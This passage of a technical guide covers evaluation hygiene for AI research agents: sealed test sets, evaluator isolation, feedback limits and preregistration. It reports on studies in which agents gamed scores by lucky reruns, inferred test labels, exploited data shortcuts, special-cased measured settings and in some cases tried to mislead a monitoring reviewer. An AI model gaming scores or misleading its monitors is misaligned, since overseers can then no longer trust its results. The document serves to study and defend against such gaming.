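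Parallel agents can share findings through a forum or database without compromising the sealed test set, as long as the findings come from the search set. But if one agent finishes early and the system posts its sealed score while the others are still searching, the set is no longer sealed for them. The system therefore has to withhold every sealed result until the last agent has stopped.

### Predictions, weights or a program

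The kind of output an agent submits determines how much can go wrong during scoring. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, shows that benchmarks differ in what they take. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions, takes predictions. MLGym, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks, takes code, weights or policies (rules for choosing actions), depending on the task.

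| The agent hands over | What the score depends on | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the test inputs | The labels and the metric; none of the agent's code runs | The agent must see the test inputs, and the file does not show how it arrived at the answers |
| Trained weights | A file format that can hold only numbers, and the evaluator's own code for running the model | The required model may not suit the method, and a change of software version may change the result |
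| A frozen program | A barrier between the running program and the labels | The program may reach the labels, the metric or the recorded score |

Predictions are the easiest to score safely, because the evaluator only has to read a file and compare it with the labels. But the agent needs the test inputs to produce them, and inputs can shape a method even without labels, as in the currency forecast where the analyst normalised all the data together. A file of predictions is also weak evidence about a method, because the evaluator cannot run the method on new data, repeat it with another seed or tell whether the described method produced the predictions.

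Even a scorer that runs no outside code has to check the submissions it receives. Shao and colleagues found a benchmark task in which an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and received a perfect score. The scoring software's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the score did not depend on that check.

If an agent submits trained weights, the evaluator can keep the test inputs private and run the model again on fresh data. *MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system of cooperating research agents, uses this approach for three game and control tasks. Its evaluator loads five trained networks from each submission and runs each with five fixed seeds in 256 parallel copies of the task, for 6,400 trials in total. Some common file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so the evaluator should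 accept only a format that stores plain numbers. Tang and colleagues also found that the same seeds gave different networks under different versions of the underlying libraries, and measured the baselines again on their own system.

A frozen program is the most informative submission because the evaluator can retrain the method with new seeds, run it on inputs that the agent never saw and inspect how it works. A program is also the most dangerous submission, because the evaluator has to run the agent's code during the test. If the evaluator loads the program into its own process, the program can access everything the evaluator can, including the labels in memory and the code that computes the score. The Connect-3 task had this weakness in addition to the labels in the image, so moving the labels to the judging step would have fixed only part of the problem.

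The remedy is to run the program in a third container that has the test inputs but no labels and no network. The program writes its predictions to a file, the system stops the container, and the evaluator scores the file like any other set of predictions. The test inputs stay hidden during development, and the agent's code never runs in a container that holds the labels. This takes some extra engineering, and tasks where the program has to interact with its surroundings need a guarded connection instead of the file.

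A submission can also include the evaluation itself. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 48 tasks based on published research code, the scoring script runs an evaluation function that the agent supplies and computes the improvement over a baseline. The researchers add several layers of validation before accepting a score. Without them, the result would be the agent's own report of its success, and a simple mistake in the agent's function could make it wrong.

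### A clean directory for every score

When an evaluator scores hundreds of submissions in the same folder, one submission can affect the scores of later ones. Its program may overwrite a scoring file, leave a cached result or change a setting, whether by accident or deliberately. Rebuilding the folder from clean originals before each scoring removes these changes, so a submission's score doesn't depend on which ones ran before it.

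In Tang and colleagues' system, the evaluators for all tasks run outside the agents' workspace, and the system restores the protected scoring files before each validation. For the game theory tasks, the evaluator rebuilds a clean directory with the original scoring and opponent files before playing 10 rounds in 10,000 simulations. It also keeps the opponent's random choices separate from the submission. In a text prediction task, the location of the validation text is blank inside the sandbox, and only the scorer outside can read the real file.

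A clean directory does not stop a program from reading exposed data while it runs, or from keeping state within a single scoring. In one AutoLab task, each program is timed five times sorting the same 50 million numbers, so it could save the result of the first trial and reuse it in the others. Shao and colleagues examined an agent whose program did not exploit this, but they recommend using a fresh secret input for each timed trial and clearing any saved state between trials.

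Tang and colleagues keep the test labels hidden, but their evaluators score every candidate on the test sets during the search, so those sets still guide it. They report each run's best held-out score, averaged over three seeds, so the results carry selection bias. In the house-price prediction task, only 292 of the 1,460 houses are held out. The comparison with other systems is more reliable than the scores themselves, since all the systems had the same evaluators and nominally the same number of attempts, but a more effective search may also be better at exploiting chance features of those 292 houses.

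Isolating the evaluator can hide its faults as well as its data. In one AutoLab task, contradictory settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. An agent that sees only the zero cannot tell whether the evaluator is broken or its own method is bad, and its developers may not check. Someone should therefore test the evaluator before the search starts by submitting a reference solution, which should score well, and an empty file, which should fail.

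### Checklist in order of setup

1. Split the data before anyone explores or normalises it. Store the sealed part on a system that takes no part in building the agent's image.
2. Build the image from a list of permitted files. Search every layer, cache and version history for test items, labels, computed answers and credentials, and record the digest.
3. Put the search evaluator in its own container with the search data only. Let it fetch submissions from the agent's workspace, and give the agent no access in return.
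4. Restrict the agent's network to a proxy that reaches the model service. Block the evaluator's outgoing connections.
5. Start each run with an empty workspace and no old logs. If memory carries over by design, write down what it may contain.
6. From inside the agent's container, try to read the protected files and reach forbidden addresses. Configure the run to stop if the isolation is missing.
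7. Test the evaluator with a reference solution and with an empty submission.
8. Run the search, and store the full logs where the agent can't change them.
9. When the search ends, save the agent's files, record their digest and halt the container.
10. Only now start the final evaluator and release its credential and the sealed set.
11. Run a submitted program in a separate container with the test inputs, but without labels or a network. Check that its predictions are complete and valid.
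12. Score the predictions in a clean directory. Keep the result from every agent and developer whose search is still going on.
13. Audit the logs and the submitted code before publishing the score.

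## What an agent learns from the scores it receives

Even a well-isolated evaluator returns scores that depend on the hidden labels, so an agent that submits often enough can learn about the labels without reading the file that holds them. How much it can learn depends on how many different scores the evaluator can return and how many scores the agent receives.

### Bits per answer

A response from an evaluator that can take m values carries at most log₂ m bits of information. Accuracy on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so one score carries at most about 10 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. An evaluator that marks each of the 1,000 items right or wrong can reveal 1,000 bits in a single response, and if the items are yes-or-no questions, the agent then knows every label.

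These limits add up over a search. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measures leakage by taking log₂ of the number of answers the evaluator could give in each round and summing over all rounds. If Karpathy's agent had received an accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no items after each of its 700 experiments, the scores could have carried about 7,000 bits, while recording all the labels takes only 1,000.

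In an ordinary search, the agent learns far less than the limit because it can roughly predict most scores. If it already knows that its method is right 80% of the time, the score adds only the chance variation from the particular items, about 5.7 bits. If a submission has a 5% chance of passing, the verdict carries about 0.3 bits on average. The agent also discards most of the information it receives if it uses the score only to choose between two methods.

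Someone who tried to fit the labels could learn much more from the scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) includes a simulation with 1,000 items in which score feedback alone raised a leaderboard result from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

Many teams can also use the same test set. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). No single developer received all of those scores, and a rival's score is of little use without the rival's program, so the total number of bits in the scores greatly overstates what anyone could have learned. ARC Prize nevertheless acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

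### Nine agents and a remote score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published in April 2026, shows what agents do with this kind of access. Its agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements to guide it. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

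The researchers measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy on the test data, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the true labels. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

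Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel, each with its own sandbox and a different, deliberately vague research direction. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code through a common store. The researchers removed the training and test labels from the sandboxes. Each agent could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned the PGR each time.

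After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23.

The agents had also found ways to raise the score without improving the method. Some tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models, so each round started from a model selected partly by luck. Agents also inferred the labels of a few test items from differences between scores. A few labels add little to the accuracy on a large test set, but the agents were not supposed to be able to learn any of them.

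Other agents found shortcuts in the data, mainly on two other tasks in which a model judged whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In coding, agents could group the solutions by the language model that had written them and see which groups were more often correct. The researchers had expected none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found ways around the fixes. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to game.

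Wen and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited submissions, "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". The OOD (out of distribution) split is the part of the test data that came from other sources. Both parts had guided the search, so neither was sealed.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Disqualifying those entries does not remove the selection bias in the remaining scores or any gaming that went undetected.

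Selection bias alone probably can't explain the difference between 0.97 and 0.23. In the example with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, the student's accuracy on a 1,000-item test would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. The best of 150 equally good methods with independent errors would then score about 0.18 above its true PGR. That would be a serious error when comparing two of the agents' methods, but it is much smaller than the 0.74 difference.

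### Capping the submissions

Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions hardly helps to prevent gaming. In their account, a cap suppressed it only when it was as tight as about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of search. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. The researchers support this with no table, figure or count of runs, and they don't list the other caps they tried. The figure of 10 is therefore an informal observation by people who watched the agents closely, rather than a measured threshold.

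The observation is plausible because selection bias grows slowly with the number of trials. For equally good methods with independent errors, cutting the submissions from 1,000 to 10 only roughly halves the bias, from 3.24 standard errors to 1.54. An agent may still be able to exploit a dataset shortcut under an even tighter cap, because a single score may be enough to confirm that the shortcut works. A cap is more effective against agents that infer test labels from their scores, since ten scores on 1,000 items carry at most 100 bits in total.

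Wen and colleagues' claim is about whether gaming occurs, and a cap could reduce score inflation without stopping the gaming. Testing this would require running the same agents under several caps and comparing their final scores with their scores on a sealed set.

A cap of 10 scores would also give the agents little feedback here. In an 800-hour search, it would allow one score every 80 hours. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could train at least 40 models for each score. In most machine-learning tasks, they could compare those models on labelled training data they had set aside. In this study the training labels were missing too, so the remote score was the only direct measure of accuracy.

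The agents found some indirect measures. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, adjusted the model so that its preference between two replies didn't depend on their order. This needs no labels, but the model's preference can be consistent and still wrong.

### Transfer to other data

The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and tested them on mathematics and coding. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code.

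The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method does more than fit the chat test items, since scores on chat items contain no information about the labels of mathematics problems. To measure how much of the 0.97 was inflation, the researchers would have needed a sealed set of chat comparisons from the same sources as the original test. The transfer figures may be somewhat too high as well if the researchers used the same test scores to tune the settings.

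A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial doesn't appear to have tested the method with a PGR of 0.97.

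The method builds on the strong model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The model, data and training systems all changed at once, so the trial can't separate overfitting from these other causes.

The out-of-distribution tests in mathematics and coding also failed to expose methods that exploited patterns in the dataset, because those methods still scored well on them. The mathematics tests used problems from the AIME contests instead of the training collection, while the coding tests used harder problems from the same collection as the training data.

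A pattern that comes from how the researchers assembled the candidate solutions remains even when the problems are new. If the most common answer is usually right in both the original and new problems, a method that picks it will pass both tests. A test exposes such a shortcut only if it differs from the original problems in the feature the shortcut uses, and nobody had predicted which features those would be. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several kinds of data and then testing their methods on entirely new datasets.

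### What the feedback describes

An agent can learn what the evaluator measures from very few scores. Gallego had three language models write faster programs for graphics processors. After each round, the model received the program's speed and correctness under each of several settings, such as input size. The software kept the new program if its combined score beat the previous best. The evaluator then scored the final program once on a further setting that the search had not used.

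In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original under the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. One of those 16 programs had a special fast path for a value shared by all the measured settings. It ran about eight times as fast as the original on those settings and 10% slower on the held-out one. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, because the hardware was already near its limit and left no room for improvement.

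Nobody had prompted the models to game the score. Their programs were faster under the measured settings, so repeating the measurements would have confirmed the gains. Repetition protects against lucky scores, but only testing the programs under other settings could reveal this kind of specialisation. Every search received detailed feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single combined score would have led to fewer special cases.

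Task descriptions can leak as much about the sealed data as scores do. Three of Gallego's descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it, all of which passed the final test. When Gallego removed the setting from the descriptions and repeated the searches, the special-case code disappeared. The agent's instructions should therefore not describe the sealed data in any detail that a program could exploit.

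### Choosing the feedback

The designer of an evaluator can limit how much each answer reveals, the number of answers, or both. The table compares the main options for a test on 1,000 items.

| Feedback | Most that one answer can reveal | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 10 bits | None |
| Score rounded to the nearest 3 points | 5 bits | Small gains usually don't show |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | The agent can't tell a near miss from a complete failure |
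| Delayed full score | 10 bits, but fewer answers arrive in time to guide the search | The agent has to wait or continue without knowing the result |
| None | 0 bits | The agent needs other data to compare its methods |

Rounding scores protects a test set less than one might expect. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined the practice on Kaggle, which rounded scores to five decimal places. With 4,000 test items, accuracy moves in steps of 0.00025, so this rounding leaves every accuracy score unchanged.

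Even rounding scores to the nearest 1/√n, about 3 points for 1,000 items, leaves half the bits in each score. Blum and Hardt prove that a strategy of combining random guesses still inflates the score under rounding this coarse. Rounding also makes an honest agent's progress harder to measure, because a real gain of one point changes the rounded score only about one time in three, and then it looks like a gain of three.

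Telling an agent only whether its submission beat the previous best reveals much less over a whole search than giving it full scores, because the answer is usually no. If 20 of 700 experiments are improvements, they can be arranged in about 2¹²⁸ ways, so the full record of answers carries about 128 bits, compared with up to 7,000 for full scores. Even so, Bertran and colleagues found that agents given only these answers did at least as well as agents given full scores. Wen and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their development notes. An agent can read the training logs to work out why an experiment failed, whereas a search program that sees only the outcome might abandon a good idea.

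Blum and Hardt's design releases a new score only if the submission clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. They used it to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, and found only small changes among the top ten. The contest had already shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the design does little harm to the rankings, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice.

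A delay works best when the agent has to submit several candidates before it receives any scores. If it submits 20 at a time, it can't use the score of one to choose the others, so it can adapt only between batches. A delay is less effective without a limit on submissions, because the agent can queue hundreds of small variations and study all the scores when they arrive.

When there is enough data, the simplest arrangement is to give detailed feedback on the search set and none on the sealed set. Anthropic's later study of research agents, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), uses this division. Its agents trained models to behave more safely, for example by deceiving less. The agents received a score for each of three to five search benchmarks, an average, and a pass or fail for general capability, but nothing from the held-out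 benchmark. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test inputs, so they couldn't change individual answers and see how the score changed.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, none of them for inferring labels. The new design may partly explain this, but the agents also used a newer model, worked on different tasks, and had to get their code approved before running it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' misbehaviour still tended to appear in their written reasoning.

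The most common offence, in 26 of the 39 cases, was to rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This works only if the leaderboard keeps the highest score. If it showed the average over all runs of a method, rerunning the method would make its score more accurate instead of higher.

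## Registering the confirmatory run in advance

Sealing a test set keeps the test data from shaping the method, but researchers can still fit their claim to the result. After seeing the scores, they can choose the metric, which runs to leave out and what counts as success, and they can often find a combination that makes the method look good. Preregistration prevents this by requiring them to put the claim, the method and the analysis in a dated, unalterable record before they see the result.

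Sealing the test set and registering the run in advance each fail without the other. Suppose a team scores a frozen method once on a perfectly sealed set and finds it no more accurate than the baseline. The team then looks at four other measures, such as accuracy on the hardest items or without the longest inputs. If the five measures were independent and the method had no real advantage on any of them, the chance that at least one would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The team could report only that measure without breaking the seal.

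Registration without a sealed test set fails in a different way, because a team can follow its registration exactly and still confirm a gain that doesn't exist. In the example of the 150 equally good methods, the winner scored 83.3% on 1,000 items although its true accuracy was 80%. A team could register the claim that this method beats 80%, freeze the code and run it on the same 1,000 items. The method would score 83.3% again, which is more than 2.6 standard errors above 80% and passes a significance test.

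Choices left open before a run can reverse its conclusion. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the language model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, a researcher could have concluded that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

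### A form in two parts

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form. Researchers complete part A before any training, describing the research question, the outcome and inputs, how the training and test data are constructed, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Before completing it, they may check the data for problems such as missing values, but not for relationships between the inputs and the outcome. They complete part B after training and validation but before the test, recording the final method, its settings and seeds, whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and every change since part A.

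For a research agent, part A should be registered before the search, and part B between the search and the confirmatory run. The choice of method can wait until part B, because a sealed set can't influence it. It is better to fix the metric in part A, because by part B the search scores show which metric makes the method look best. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting re-posts on social media. With the same data and model specification, accuracy was close to 100% for predicting whether a message would get at least ten re-posts, but the model explained only about 35% of the variance in the number of re-posts. Both figures can be correct on sealed data, but a paper that reports only the first misleads readers about how predictable re-posting is.

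The researchers tried the form with six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions. Each student had to predict teenage depression from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Several students treated part A as a list of options to try, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to one. One student had registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean, later preferred the most common value, but kept to the mean because of the form.

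Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three would have kept to the registered plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example to try a smaller model or different settings, which could have compromised the test estimate unless they reported it. Five of the six still saw benefits in the form.

The trial can't show how much registration reduces bias, because it had six students, no comparison group and a hypothetical question. But it suggests that a form alone won't prevent repeated testing, since all six students had completed both parts and three still described going back to the test data. A scaffold can enforce the rule instead, by having the final evaluator open the sealed set only after it receives a registration and score only one method per registration.

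Few AI researchers have any outside reason to preregister their studies. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), publication venues for AI research did not require preregistration. In 2026, Vaccaro was still urging conferences, journals and funders to make it standard.

### What to freeze

The method is the easiest part to freeze, because a cryptographic hash can identify it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, such as the digest that identifies a container image. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The team can publish the hash before the confirmatory run and the files afterwards, so anyone can check that they match.

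A hash doesn't show when somebody computed it, so the team also needs a date from an independent party. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted provide one and let researchers keep the document private at first. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a commit to a code repository could also provide the date. Since a programmer can set the date of a commit, the team should send the commit to a server that records when it arrives.

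| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The comparison, the kind of data it covers, and whether it concerns one trained model or a method |
| Method | Hashes of the code, weights and container image; the full text of any prompts |
| Baseline | The same details, and how much tuning it received |
| Sealed set | Its hash, its size and how the team separated it |
| Metric | The exact formula; if a language model does the grading, its version and prompt |
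| Seeds | The full list, and how to combine the results |
| Exclusions | Which items or runs to leave out, and on what grounds |
| Threshold | The test, the significance level and the smallest gain that counts as success |
| Crashes | What counts as a crash, how many retries to allow, and what score a failed run receives |
| History | How many methods, prompts and models the team tried before this one |

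A team that uses a commercial language model usually can't hash the model's weights. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without renaming it. Running the method and the baseline on the same day gives further protection against such changes. Vaccaro also asks for the history of earlier trials, because those trials, though legitimate, affect how much a reader should trust the result.

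The rule for handling crashed runs can decide which method wins. Suppose a new method averages 84% accuracy on eight seeds and crashes on two, while the baseline averages 82% on all ten. If the team leaves out the crashed runs, the new method wins by 2 points. If the team scores each crashed run at 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, the new method averages 77.2% and loses by 4.8 points. Either rule may be reasonable, depending on whether a user could simply restart the program, but the team has to choose one before it knows which runs crashed.

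### How many items the test needs

A registered threshold is of little use if the sealed set is too small to show whether the method meets it. Power is the probability that a test will detect a gain of a given size if the gain is real, and researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. When two methods are tested on the same items, power depends on the number of items, the difference in accuracy and how often the methods agree (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020). The standard procedure is McNemar's test, which ignores the items that both methods get right or both get wrong and checks whether one method is right on more of the remaining items than chance would explain.

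Suppose the new method is truly 2 points more accurate than the baseline, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the items. Then only the new method is right on 6% of the items, and only the baseline is right on 4%. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so the standard error of the measured gain is about √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which exactly one method is right and n is the number of items.

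For a two-sided test at 5% significance, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that line 80% of the time, the true gain g has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. Solving g = 2.8 × √(d/n) for n gives

n = 7.84 × d / g² = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960.

The test therefore needs about 2,000 items. The methods will disagree on about 200 of them, and the new method should win about 120 of those.

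| True gain | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 245 | 490 | 980 |

Halving the gain the test must detect quadruples the number of items it needs. The team can estimate the disagreement rate from the selection set before it opens the sealed set. If the sealed set has a fixed size, the same formula gives the smallest gain the test can reliably detect, and the team can register that figure instead.

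With 200 items and the same true gain of 2 points, the standard error is 2.2 points and the test would detect the gain only about one time in seven. To be detected, the measured gain would have to be at least 4.4 points, more than twice the true gain. A small sealed set can therefore produce an exaggerated result even when everyone follows the rules.

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found this problem in research on answering questions about long videos. Most systems show a language model only a few frames, and researchers compete on how to choose them. Lin repeatedly drew 200 questions at random from a set of 900 and compared two methods. In 35.8% of the draws, the method that scored lower on all 900 questions scored higher. The smallest gains that 200 questions could reliably detect were 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in the field report gains of 1 to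 5 points from a few hundred questions.

The registration needs a separate rule for small differences, because failing to find a gain doesn't prove there isn't one. On all 900 questions, Lin's best method of choosing frames beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.1. A further test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction, but a gain of 3 points remains possible. The registration should state which results would count as success, which would rule out a useful gain, and which would leave the question open.

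The formula becomes unreliable when there are only a few disagreements, so an exact calculation is better. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses an exact calculation for pairs of matched prompts. With 12 disagreeing pairs, the test reaches 80% power only if about 87% of them go the same way. For a 75 to 25 split, it needs about 30 disagreeing pairs. The researchers therefore increased one part of the test from 30 to 50 prompt pairs, but they acknowledge that even 50 can detect only strong asymmetries.

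### More items do not replace more seeds

A test set of 2,000 items is enough to compare two trained models. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires accounting for variation between random seeds, which more test items can't reduce.

If each method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, k seeds per method contribute √(2/k) points to the standard error of the difference. The table combines this with the error from the items, again with 10% disagreement.

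| Items | Seeds per method | Error from items | Error from seeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Detecting a gain of 2 points with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 0.71 points. Using ten times as many items with a single seed leaves the error well above that, but 4,000 items and ten seeds are enough. The calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty from the items, because averaging over seeds also smooths out some of the disagreement. It slightly understates the uncertainty from the seeds, because the team has to estimate how much they vary.

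A claim about a research agent also requires repeated searches. In their study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' software to see which mattered. Without the forum where agents shared results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for the full system. Each figure came from a single search, and when the researchers repeated a condition, its results differed by more than the conditions differed from each other. They therefore call the comparison suggestive. More test items wouldn't have reduced this variation, because it came from the searches.

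### Ten alignment failures

The study, from August 2026, records more of what agents plan before they see a score than most studies do. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

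Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method's motivation, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The software froze the paper under a permanent identifier and published the same text with the score. The agent therefore couldn't invent a new rationale for the method after seeing the score.

A monitoring model read the code and checked that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially or the paper left out an essential detail. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so the agent needed a new approval after any edit. The evaluator did not score anything without one.

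The evaluator scored the methods on the three to five search benchmarks and on a hidden benchmark, which operating-system permissions prevented the agents from accessing. The hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour in new circumstances. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing, the model used tools in the hidden benchmark but not in the search benchmarks.

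The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to pick a finalist for each failure, so they needed another test. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody had used the Petri scores to choose among these methods.

On the hidden benchmark, the method at the top of the search leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect there and each comparison were a coin toss, this result would occur about once in a thousand times. The methods picked for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, they beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

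The number of benchmarks used in the search affected whether gains carried over to other benchmarks. When the agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one unseen benchmark and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. Three similar searches on disguised harmful requests also produced gains that did not carry over.

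The Petri audits also gave a rough idea of how much the last part of the search helped. For deception, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method in the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of the improvement. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they don't claim that further search is useless.

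The study's capability check was less powerful than its wording suggests. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on a general benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 items per benchmark, this rule detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't establish that capability is unchanged. McNemar's test on the same items would have been more sensitive, and the smallest drop it could detect would have been worth stating in advance.

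The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best methods did better on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. But the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is a search score because the Petri audit had guided the search, whereas in the main study Petri was a clean test.

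The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Of these, 26 were reruns made in the hope of a better score by chance, ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

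Registering a hash of the code doesn't stop an agent from rerunning it for a better score, since the same approved code can score differently each time. If the registration also names the seeds and requires the average over all of them, rerunning the code offers no advantage.

The frozen papers registered methods but no expected score or threshold for success, and the template did not allow them to claim any outcome. Freezing them protects against explanations invented afterwards, but with 1,601 frozen papers, somebody could still report whichever method scored highest. To register the confirmatory run, the researchers would also have needed to specify, for each failure, the rule for choosing the finalist, the number of audits and training seeds, and the Petri improvement that would count as success.

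### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to economic research. The search uses four files. An instruction contract describes the goal, the rules and the number of experiments. A fixed evaluator runs each candidate on the same data and returns one score. The agent may edit only one script, and a log records every attempt, including failures. After the search, the researcher scores the selected script once on holdout data that the agent did not have.

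Shin tested the protocol on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The script had to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into one. The simple average is known to be hard to beat, and an earlier study by Diebold and Shin had not resolved how to tune a more elaborate method in real time. In three separate searches, Claude Code ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin then assembled the holdout, which covers the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025.

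The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors (root mean squared error) relative to the simple average, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset average A, from the earlier study | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Subset average B, from the earlier study | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
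| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the simple average during the search, but Run 3 did worse than the average on the holdout. Run 3 had also looked better than Run 1 before the holdout test. Run 2 remained the best, although its improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. Changes in the economy may explain some of the shrinkage, since the holdout covers a different period that includes the pandemic.

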